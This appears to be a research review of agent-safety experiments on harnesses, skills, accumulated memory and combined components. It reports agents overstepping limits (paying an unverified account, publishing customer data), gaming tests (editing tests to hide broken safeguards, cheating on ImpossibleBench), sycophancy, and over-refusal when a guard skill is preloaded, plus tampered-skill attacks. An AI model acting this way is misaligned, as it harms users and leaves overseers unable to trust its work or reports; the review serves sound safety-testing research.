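Five combinations of model and harness appear in both benchmarks, though perhaps in slightly different versions. The table shows the share of unsafe runs.

| Model and harness | OpenSkillRisk | SkillSafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 17.1% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5.1 in Codex | 18.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 19.4% | 44.5% |
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 20.9% | 33.5% |
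| Gemini 3 Flash in Gemini CLI | 43.7% | 48.4% |

GLM-5.1 in Codex is the second safest agent on Liu and colleagues' benchmark but the least safe on SkillSafetyBench. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues gave every agent a system prompt that put the user's goals above the skill's instructions. Another is that much of the danger in SkillSafetyBench is hidden in ordinary-looking files around the skill. When Jin and colleagues removed those files, the attacks that relied on them succeeded far less often, so the skill alone wasn't enough.

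Their results also show that the effect of the harness depends on the model. Moving GLM-5.1 from Claude Code to Codex raised its unsafe rate by 17 points, but the same move changed MiniMax-M2.7's rate by less than one point. A tester who had tried only MiniMax-M2.7 would have concluded that the harness made no difference.

### Adding a skill as a safeguard

Skills can also counteract each other. Liu and colleagues wrote a guard skill that explains the common dangers of third-party skills and added it to four of their agents. When the agents had to decide whether to load the guard, the share of unsafe runs fell by an average of 3 percentage points. When the researchers loaded it in advance, the share fell by 16 points. Agents often don't load the guard themselves because they don't recognize the danger.

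Loading the guard in advance also made the agents refuse more harmless work. In a separate test with 40 harmless skills, they blocked or refused 22.5% of the tasks, compared with 1.9% when the guard was available but not loaded in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of unsafe runs with the guard loaded, at 7.2%, but it also refused 60% of the harmless tasks.

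## Experiments on memory that builds up over time

A tester can switch the office agent's memory on or off, but "on" covers many different states. The agent adds to its notes after every task, so its memory on Friday differs from its memory on Monday. A safety test on the day of installation covers only the empty memory, which lasts until the agent finishes its first task.

Memory can cause harm without any attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that keeps notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant copies the first patient's details into its reply. The researchers call this temporal memory contamination: the agent stores something harmless, retrieves it during a later request, and uses it where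 it doesn't belong.

### Separating memory from the passage of time

A rise in an agent's total number of violations over months of work doesn't by itself show that accumulated memory makes the agent less safe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had an agent work through 1,867 emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001, in a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's total rose, but so did the total for an agent with no memory. Emails became more frequent and more sensitive as the company headed for bankruptcy, so any agent would have had more chances to disclose something it shouldn't. A running total also can't fall, so it would rise even if the agent broke rules at a constant rate.

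The researchers therefore kept the requests fixed and changed only the memory:

1. Empty the memory, then rebuild it from the first ℓ tasks of a fixed stream.
2. Freeze it.
3. Give the agent a fixed set of harmless requests, called probes, without letting it store anything from them.
4. Repeat each probe with the same model and settings but no memory.
5. Count a violation as memory-induced only if a judge model flags the reply with memory, the reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.
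6. Repeat all this for a larger ℓ, in steps of 200 tasks.

Let Uₐ(x, ℓ) be 1 if probe x produces a memory-induced violation under memory design a after ℓ tasks, and 0 if not. The violation rate at exposure ℓ is the average over the probe set T:

qₐ(ℓ) = (1/|T|) Σ Uₐ(x, ℓ), summed over every x in T

If 16 of 40 probes produce memory-induced violations, the rate is 0.4. Chance can inflate this rate. A probe that fails in 10% of runs regardless of memory will fail with memory and pass without it in 9% of pairs (0.1 × 0.9), though the matching requirement in step 5 should remove many of these. The rate also leaves out probes where memory prevents a violation, so it doesn't measure memory's net effect.

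The choice of probes matters even more. The researchers drew one set at random. They drew a harder set from harmless requests that had already caused a violation with at least one memory design in a pilot, so rates on that set don't estimate how often failures occur in real use. If one real request in a hundred were as risky as those in the hard set, a violation rate of 0.4 on that set would add only about four violations per thousand requests. The random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

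### Memory design and length

The tests used Enron mailboxes and two invented streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. The table shows five of the eight memory designs. The researchers scored each design from its code and retrieval logs, without looking at the safety results.

| Memory design | Preference for recent entries (0 to 1) | Summaries as a share of retrieved entries | Violation rate as memory grew |
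|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | 1.0 | 0% | Flat |
| Long-term memory | 0.0 | 0% | Rose |
| Generative Agents | 0.5 | 15% | Rose |
| MemTree | 0.1 | 45% | Rose |
| Self-Controlled Memory | 0.4 | 80% | Rose |

On the invented streams, the four designs whose rates rose reached about 0.3 to 0.5, while short-term memory often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron data were lower, at 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in the same order.

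How far back a design searches seems to explain much of the difference. Short-term memory returns only the latest few entries, so an old record can't resurface. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also blame summaries. In one case, a summary had merged two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range for European staff, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. Such errors happen, but the evidence that summaries drive the general rise is weaker, because the rate also rose for long-term memory, which returns no summaries.

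To test whether task order matters, the researchers shuffled the stream, first in blocks of 50 tasks and then task by task. The rise largely persisted after block shuffling, and for several designs it persisted after full shuffling too. The rate fell substantially for MemTree, which merges related entries into a tree of summaries. So for most designs, the amount and content of memory matter more than task order, but testers of a tree-structured store should use a realistic sequence.

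### Errors by the judge

The judge overcounted memory-induced violations, so the true rates may be about half the published ones. Human annotators checked 855 pairs of replies and confirmed only 81 of the 161 that the judge had flagged, though they found no violations that it had missed. In the registrar stream, only 29% of the flags were correct. The annotators agreed with the judge's label on 90.6% of all pairs, but high agreement is easy to reach when most pairs contain no such violation.

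Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rate equally at every memory length and so can't create a trend, but their own counts cast some doubt on this. Among replies rated safe in the human check, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of those written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. If having memory affects the false-alarm rate, the amount of memory may affect it too. In 26 cases, for example, the judge mistook a person's own record for someone else's, and a longer memory holds more such records. Publishing the false-alarm rate for each memory length would show whether these errors could create a trend.

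### Planted credentials

A second experiment by the same group needed no judge. It used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on the user's own computer, can access files and the shell, and keep their memory in plain text files. The researchers planted unique strings as credentials. An agent could read them as part of its work, but failed if any appeared in its reply, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls.

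For each of 20 software tasks, the memory contained the agent's own earlier note describing an unsafe procedure. The researchers surrounded this note with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of routine exchanges with developers. Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, most steeply for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Claude Opus 4.6. No agent pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4 reached a violation rate of 0.10 (2 tasks) on OpenClaw and 0.30 (6 tasks) on SecLaw, a difference that chance could explain.

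Since the unsafe note was the same throughout, the surrounding text must have changed how the agents treated it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a long memory dilutes the model's attention to safety, and that constant talk of services and settings makes handling credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the added text was both long and full of such talk. Adding the same amount of text about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help distinguish them.

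For the office assistants, the researchers also built a detector that checks, before the agent replies, whether the request and the retrieved entries concern the same people and details. It caught 97.0% of the memory-induced violations on the medical stream and 98.4% on the registrar stream. Based on its published scores, roughly half of its warnings were false on the medical stream and 60% on the registrar stream. These figures were calculated by treating the judge's labels as correct, so they would not reveal any of the judge's mistakes that the detector may have learned. The detector could still be useful where a false alarm does little harm, for instance if the agent just answers again without memory.

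### Permissions that outlive their task

A memory can cause harm even when it is true, recent and about the right person. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) showed this with permissions. An agent first did one of 20 minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then started a new session with a high-stakes task and gave the agent its note, the raw transcript of the chore, or nothing. A model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10, and those of the later tasks at 9.

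Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In the later session, the user asked the model to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model applied it in none of the ten runs without memory and in all ten runs with the note.

The agent had, in effect, written its own no-ask instruction. If the office agent did the same, a tester could switch off the official no-ask instruction, leave memory on, and record the instruction as off while the agent's own version still applied.

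Overgeneralisation can happen when the agent writes a note or when it later acts on that note. A raw transcript preserves the original circumstances, so any harm it causes must arise when the agent acts on it. Across 200 scenarios in which the agent should have asked the user first, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 0.5% of runs without memory, 33% with transcripts and 80% with notes. Both writing and acting therefore contribute, although notes and transcripts also differ in length and style.

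Reading the notes isn't enough to catch the problem. A model judged 93% of 599 notes broader than the user's instruction, but even those rated fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

Liang and colleagues found a similar effect in programming. Over ten sessions, an agent correctly updated outdated tests for code it couldn't edit, and kept a note of how it did so. It then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the locked code was broken, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The researchers counted how often the agent changed the test so it no longer detected the fault. They also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating.

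The table shows how many percentage points the notes added to each failure rate. The first column is the average for everyday and coding scenarios.

| Claude model | Acting without asking | Hiding a broken safeguard | Cheating on ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 67 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 | 79 | 16 |
| Opus 4.7 | 53 | 65 | 19 |
| Opus 4.8 | 14 | 36 | 45 |
| Fable 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

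Stronger models aren't consistently safer or less safe with memory. In both the Sonnet and Opus families, the newer model was less affected by the permission notes but cheated more on ImpossibleBench. Fable 5, the strongest of the five, barely changed on any of the three tests.

The ImpossibleBench column counts runs that hit a limit of 300 messages as honest, so it needs careful reading. Among finished runs, Opus 4.7 cheated 88% of the time without notes and 95% with them, so much of its increase in the table comes from finishing more often. Fable 5's rate among finished runs rose from 22% to 34%, which is less reassuring than the 1 in the table. Opus 4.8's rose from 60% to 95%, so its increase is large whether or not unfinished runs are counted.

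Liang and colleagues chose only later tasks that fell outside the original permission or procedure. Like the hard probe set, their scenarios show what memory can do, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

### Agents that learn from their own successes

Some agents store lessons from past tasks to improve. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gave an early warning that this can make an agent less safe. The programming agent it tested initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. The agent then spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and distilling strategies from them. With those strategies in its context, it refused only 54.4% of the harmful requests, and the share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

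That comparison leaves open whether the lessons or just the longer prompt caused the damage. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents learned only from harmless tasks and then received harmful ones. In a control condition, the researchers removed the retrieved lessons and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table gives the share of harmful browser tasks that succeeded.

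| Model | Before learning | With lessons | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer instructions alone had almost no effect. On household tasks, the five models' average rose from 23% to 30% with lessons but stayed at 23% with longer instructions. This is evidence against dilution as the explanation for the credential results, but it is not decisive, because these agents retrieved only three lessons at a time, while the credential test added up to 20,000 tokens. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also suggests that memory content is responsible, since harmful answers fell substantially when the testers removed a memory they had built to resemble the product of bad past experience.

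Part of the harm comes from the agent becoming more competent, as with skills. Zhao and colleagues inspected household cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. In 18–39% of them, depending on the model, the lesson had mainly fixed a formatting mistake that previously stopped the agent from completing the task. Most of the other cases involved general habits of finishing tasks, or steps that were harmless in the original task but dangerous in the new one.

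The timing of the decline varies. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, which checked safety every 20 tasks, the failure rate jumped early and then stayed high. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and found no change in safety until round 60, when it dropped sharply. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn praise. This was one simulated history with ten test requests per check, so the exact round means little. But it shows that an agent that passes a safety check at round 50 can fail soon afterwards because of a single experience.

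Simple fixes help only partly. Shao and colleagues lowered their programming agent's harmful success rate from 20.6% to 13.1% by telling it to treat memories as references, not rules. When Zhao and colleagues let agents also store examples of refusals, the agents did less harm but refused more harmless tasks.

### Memories about the user

Personal facts can make a harmful request look innocent. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that knew its user liked hiking, interpreted a harmful request as a question about campfires, and gave detailed instructions. They sent 750 harmful requests to chat agents that each used one of five memory systems, and they tested each system with five models. The memories came from harmless conversations with ten fictional users, and each agent retrieved three memories per request. The averages below are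 calculated from the published rates.

| Memory system | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Mem0 | 22% |
| MemOS | 25% |
| LDAgent | 25% |
| A-Mem | 25% |
| MemU | 26% |

All five systems made the models less safe, and the choice of system mattered less than having memory at all. The increases of 15.8% to 243.7% that the paper reports are relative. The smallest was from 23.1% to 26.8%, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9%. Guo and colleagues conclude that detailed memory with broad recall reduces safety the most, and that Mem0 reduces it the least because its entries are more abstract. Mem0 had the lowest rate for four of the five models, but A-Mem, which stores detailed episodes, had the lowest for GPT-4o. The systems also differ in many other ways.

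The number of retrieved entries had a clearer effect. With LDAgent on GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 23% without memory, 25% with one entry, 28% with three and 31% with ten. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, failures rose mainly on harmful requests related to that theme.

Memory can also distort an agent's judgment of the user's work. Liang and colleagues had users ask for kindness after a painful event, and the agents' notes carried over to unrelated tasks. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%. With notes from users who wanted strict criticism, Opus 4.7 instead found fault with 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

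In Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues' *PersistBench* (2026), the median chat model gave in to a user's stored beliefs on 97% of the relevant test cases. But the researchers had searched for combinations of memory and question that reliably cause failures, so the figure reflects the worst cases, not typical use.

### What a tester should sample

These experiments describe different failures, and each needs its own kind of memory and probe.

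| Explanation | What the memory must contain | Probe that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage between contexts | Similar people or cases | A question about one client when a similar client is on file |
| Stale facts | Details that have since changed | A request that includes the correction |
| Habits generalised too far | A one-off permission, routine or success | A high-stakes task that resembles a trivial one |
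| Harm made to look legitimate | Personal facts that fit the request | A harmful request related to the user's interests |

A defence against one failure may not work against another. The detector that compares people and details would probably miss an overgeneralised permission, because the note and the request come from the same user.

Summaries also make agents less safe in some experiments and safer in others. They can combine facts about two clients into a false one, and a short note can omit the circumstances that limited a permission. But abstract entries may leave out the personal details that make a harmful request seem reasonable. A firm therefore can't use a single ranking of memory designs to choose a safe one.

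For the office agent, a tester could vary three components of memory instead of only turning it on or off. These could be its length (1, 5, 50 or 500 tasks), its content (similar clients, changed facts or one-off permissions), and how it is retrieved (newest entries or most similar ones). That makes 24 combinations, but a pairwise array can cover every pair of values in 12 tests, plus one test with no memory. The tester should include short lengths because one session of test repairs was enough for Sonnet 4.6 to hide 52% of broken safeguards.

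*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) measured recall, not safety, and found that the memory design that led after three weeks of history had fallen behind after nine. Its recall of early facts had dropped from 96% to 72%. An agent can't leak a record it has lost, so testers should measure recall alongside violations to avoid mistaking lost memory for safe behavior.

Each combination also needs several memories that were built up separately. Liang and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 hid 8% of faults after five sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each figure comes from 600 runs but only six notes, and two bad notes out of six could produce a rate of 33%. If one history in ten leads an agent to write a dangerous note, a tester needs 29 histories for a 95% chance of getting at least one such note. Running the agent more times with each history does not reduce that number.

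Freezing the memory makes this practical, because the tester can copy a finished memory and use it for any number of probes. But probing a frozen memory can't show what happens when an agent learns from its own mistakes, as the refund agent did. In some runs, the agent should therefore keep writing to its memory while the tester periodically repeats the fixed probes on copies of it.

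## Experiments that vary several components at once

An experiment that adds one tool or skill to an agent can't show whether the effect depends on what else the harness has loaded. Researchers also have to test combinations of components, in a design called a factorial experiment. Few of these experiments have been run on agents. Those that vary individual components measure how well agents do their tasks, not how safe they are. Most of those that measure safety vary larger units, such as the entire model and the entire harness.

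### Three tools in eight combinations

*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small, clear example, though not about safety. An agent translates 400 textbook theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The agent can be given a compiler that reports errors, a search tool for definitions, and rough drafts from a smaller specialised model. The table gives the percentage of theorems it translated faithfully.

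| Other tools | Without compiler | With compiler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 61.3 |
| Drafts | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Search | 33.0 | 62.0 |
| Search and drafts | 36.0 | 60.5 |

Search added about 12 points without the compiler and about 1 point with it, an interaction of −11 points, probably because the compiler's error messages already contain much of what the search tool would find. Drafts added about 4 points without the compiler and subtracted 2 with it.

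Adding search to the agent with no tools gains 13 points, but removing it from the agent with all three loses less than 2. An experiment that varied only search would therefore have given a different answer depending on which agent it started with. The experiments on tools, skills and memory in the previous sections also each started with a single configuration, so the effects they measured may be larger or smaller in an agent with other components.

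The eight scores also give a three-way interaction of 2.7 points, since the interaction between search and the compiler is −12.5 points without drafts and −9.8 with them. With 400 theorems, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

### Four harness designs, six models

The largest crossed experiment on safety is by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Six models answered the same questions in four ways:

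- directly, with one call to the model;
- in a ReAct loop, where the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools (a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the prompt);
- with a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews the answer for bias, falsehood and flattery before the first copy revises it;
- by map-reduce, where the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a last call combines the answers.

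The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and a set of model-written questions for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the opinion the user has expressed. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis in advance and analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers collected. Most of the excluded answers were 2,000 sycophancy answers that the provider had generated with the wrong Gemini model, so the sycophancy results cover five models.

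Overall, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% in the ReAct loop, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. The ReAct and critic results are within 2 points of the direct result, a margin Gringras had decided beforehand to treat as no practical difference. Map-reduce produced about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions than direct answering did.

These averages hide a lot of variation, even with the models pooled. The next table shows the change from direct answers, in percentage points, for only the questions with a usable answer under both designs.

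| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic looks neutral overall because its gains on two benchmarks offset its loss on BBQ, where it made the models too cautious. Accuracy on BBQ fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer. The models were slightly better at recognizing when the answer was missing.

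### A small average and large opposite effects

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the scores each factor explains. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% and the harness design 0.5%. There are two reasons why the harness could still matter despite explaining so little of the variation.

Measuring effects on yes-or-no outcomes as a share of variance makes them look tiny. Each answer scores 1 or 0, and about 74% of answers are safe, so the total variance is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19. The four harness averages lie between 1 and 5 points from their mean, and the average squared distance is about 0.0009. That is just under 0.5% of the total variance, even though one of the designs fails an extra time in every 14 questions. Most of the remaining variation is between individual questions. The choice of benchmark explains a large share because safe rates for direct answers range from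 34% on sycophancy to 91% on BBQ, which reflects how hard the questions are and what each benchmark counts as safe.

The other reason is cancellation. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce moved the models in opposite directions.

| Model | Resisted the user's opinion, direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
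| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The pooled rate went from 33.8% to 34.2%. With 500 questions per model, the standard error of each change is about 3 points, so the changes for Opus and Llama are far too large to be due to chance. A firm that switched Opus to map-reduce based on the pooled figure would have made its system much more sycophantic.

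Gringras offers a partial explanation. Under map-reduce, the model writes the sub-questions, and it sometimes copies the user's politics, values or opinions into them. Opus did so on 50% of the questions and Llama on 26%. Opus resisted the user's opinion 46.0% of the time when it left these details out, close to its direct rate, but only 18.7% of the time when it copied them. For Llama the figures were 35.8% and 12.4%. The two groups contain different questions, so some other difference between the questions may account for the gap. If the explanation is right, though, part of the harness's effect comes from text the model writes during the run, which a tester can't set in advance.

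### The missing answer options

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the options when it split a question into sub-questions. In 150 recorded runs, 75 of the original inputs contained options, but at most five of the inputs at any one sub-question position did. The calls that handled the sub-questions treated them as open questions, and the last call then had to match their answers to options those calls had not been given.

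To check how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every sub-question and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models.

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

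Together, the models recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or 60%. Opus recovered nearly all of its lost answers and Llama recovered none. The restored version also told the models to consider the options, so that wording may explain some of the recovery. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the original loss, because when Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

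So a large part of the headline drop comes from damage to the test question, and that part is little evidence of whether the models became more willing to do harm. Question format affects scores even without a harness. When five models answered the same sycophancy questions in their own words, they resisted the user's opinion 53.3% of the time, compared with 33.7% in multiple-choice form. GPT-5.2 led in multiple-choice form but fell behind Opus when the models answered in their own words. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the others, which may account for part of the gap.

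The same kind of loss could still do damage in real work. If the office agent split a client's request into parts and passed each part to a helper call without the client policy, those calls would lack a rule that the main agent had in its context. A tester can check for this by searching the text of every call for the instructions it should contain.

### Can one score describe a model?

Gringras also asked whether a model's average over the four benchmarks and four designs would tell a buyer how it ranks on other benchmarks and designs. The generalizability coefficient, G, measures this:

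G = stable variance ÷ (stable variance + variance due to the choice of tests)

The stable variance comes from differences between models that persist across tests. A coefficient of 1 means that other tests of the same kind would rank the models identically, and 0 means that the ranking depends entirely on the choice of tests. The estimated coefficient was 0.251. The published stable variance of 0.00069 corresponds to a typical difference of about 2.6 percentage points between models, compared with about 4.5 points of variation from the choice of tests.

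The 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, almost the whole scale. Only five models had complete data, so leaving out or repeating one or two of them changes the estimate greatly. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, while using the data from before the exclusions lowers it to 0.00. The experiment therefore can't show that a combined safety score is useless, but it gives a buyer no reason to trust one. Gringras recommends reporting a separate score for each model, harness and benchmark. More tests would raise the coefficient slowly. Gringras projects about 0.51 with eight harness designs and twelve benchmarks.

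Another limit is that Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, though map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points when the analysis excluded Opus. More importantly, the models only answered questions. The ReAct loop had no tools that could do damage, and the models called a tool in only a quarter of its runs. Its near-zero average is therefore weak evidence about agents that can send payments or delete files, where the tool experiments found much larger drops in refusal.

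### All 32 combinations of five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports the most complete experiment on individual components, though it measured task performance, not safety. The five components are short blocks of instructions for planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu tested all 32 combinations on 100 questions that require looking up several facts, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small and old model. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how closely the words of each answer match the correct one.

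The agent scored 0.284 with tool use alone, 0.210 with all five components and 0.047 with none. Over ten repeats of the main configurations, tool use alone averaged 0.233 and all five averaged 0.177. On a set of maths problems, the best combination was tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, which solved 43%, compared with 24% for all five components.

To describe how the components combine, Liu fitted a pairwise model:

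f(S) = c + Σ wᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here S is a configuration and f(S) is its predicted score. Each sᵢ is 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off. The constant c is the predicted score with everything off, wᵢ is what component i adds by itself, and Jᵢⱼ is the additive interaction between components i and j. With five components, the model has one constant, five separate effects and ten interactions, which makes 16 numbers to estimate from 32 scores.

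The pairwise model explained 93.7% of the variation in the scores, and a simpler model without the Jᵢⱼ terms explained 91.6%. Liu then left out one configuration at a time, refitted each model to the other 31, and predicted the missing score. The simpler model explained 87.2% of the variation in this test, but the pairwise model explained only 74.8% because its ten Jᵢⱼ terms had mostly fitted noise.

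Across all 32 scores, the components' effects mostly add up, as Liu concludes, but only because one component dominates. In the published scores, tool use alone explains 86% of the variation. Part of this is an artefact, because the tool-use block also contains the instructions for submitting the final answer. Among the 16 configurations that include tool use, the separate effects of the other four components explain only 37% of the variation.

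Liu found a three-way interaction among tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. Adding either structured reasoning or reflection to tool use lowered the score by about 0.07, but adding both lowered it by only 0.013. The three-way interaction is +0.175, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu calls it exploratory.

The repeats make it look weaker. Half of the calculation uses the four configurations with tool use on and planning and memory off. In those configurations, the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection was +0.126 in the original run but only +0.045 when averaged over ten repeats. There are no published repeats for the other half. The 16 scores with tool use vary about as much as a single configuration's score does between repeats, so one run of each configuration isn't enough to tell which of the smaller interactions are real.

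The effect of combining components also depended on the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the small Llama model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score by the same amount, though the larger model was run only once. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398 in nearly every configuration Liu tried, so these interactions may largely disappear in stronger models, at least on questions like these.

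### Models and harnesses when agents can do damage

The best evidence on harmful actions comes from *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models in up to five harnesses for programming agents, making 51 combinations. Each of the 212 tasks gives the agent ordinary software work that contains a danger, such as a package that steals passwords, and a program then checks whether the harm happened.

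An agent that can't do the work may look safe, so each task has a harmless version that requires the same steps. An agent is scored on a task only if it completed the harmless version in all four attempts. The task counts as harmful if the agent did the damage in any of four runs, so the scores are higher than the rate of harm per run. The table gives the percentage of scored tasks that counted as harmful for five of the strongest models.

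| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi | Twins completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 | 93–97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | – | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 84–95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 94–97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 91–98% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | – | 56.5 | 57.4 | 95–99% |

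Competence explains little of the difference in harm rates. In Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both completed 97.2% of the twins, but Qwen did harm on 24.3% of the tasks and GPT on 63.6%.

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a model-by-harness interaction. It completed 96.2% of the twins in both Mini-SWE-agent and Codex, but its harm score was 28.4% in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex. This 49-point difference is more than ten times its standard error. For the other eight models tested in both harnesses, switching to Codex changed the score by at most about 5 points, and three of them became slightly safer. A tester who had tried any of those eight would have expected Codex to make little difference to GLM. In Jin and colleagues' benchmark of tampered skills, an earlier GLM model similarly did worse in Codex than in Claude Code.

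Feng and colleagues' totals only weakly support their conclusion that the harness matters more for stronger models. Apart from GLM, the strong models' scores vary by 6 to 15 points between harnesses, and the two weakest models' scores vary by 8 and 11. The weakest models also did harm on 81% to 98% of the tasks in every harness, which leaves them little room to get worse.

One possible cause is an instruction in Codex to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", which Mini-SWE-agent and Pi don't have. In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to let anyone download a firm's internal support files. The model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but then reasoned that the harness required it to work without asking for approval, and published the files. In another run with the same harness, it concluded that the instruction had no bearing on safety and stopped.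 The Codex instruction resembles the office agent's no-ask instruction, but it can't fully explain GLM's behavior, since the other models had the same instruction. The harnesses also differ in their tools and in how they manage the context, so isolating the instruction's effect would require moving it alone from one harness to another.

The researchers also switched off approval requests and other built-in protections in Codex and Claude Code, so the scores don't apply to those products under stricter settings.

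In a smaller experiment, reported in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) paired permissive and restrictive system prompts with both familiar and new attack messages on five models. Leong found that the effect of the system prompt depended on the attack message, and vice versa, and that both effects depended on the model. But each system prompt came with its own matching user request, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the system prompt from that of the request.

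### How many components does a failure need?

Covering arrays are efficient only if most failures depend on a few components. Crossed experiments seem like the natural way to check whether this is true of agents. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how much of the explained variation comes from single factors, pairs and larger combinations. A factor is anything the researchers varied, including the model.

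| Data | Outcome | Single factors | Pairs | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Task performance | 96% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| Liu, all 32 configurations | Task performance | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| Liu, the 16 with tool use | Task performance | 37% | 41% | 23% |
| Gringras | Safe answers | 30% | 58% | 12% |

The last row leaves out the benchmark's own effect, which mostly reflects how hard the questions are. The other rows include some noise, especially in the column for three or more.

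For average task performance, single components and pairs explain most of the variation, at least when one component is as important as the compiler or the tool-use block. For safe answers, pairs matter more than single factors. Opus and Llama also moved in opposite directions, which is harder to explain because it involves three factors: the model, the harness and the kind of question.

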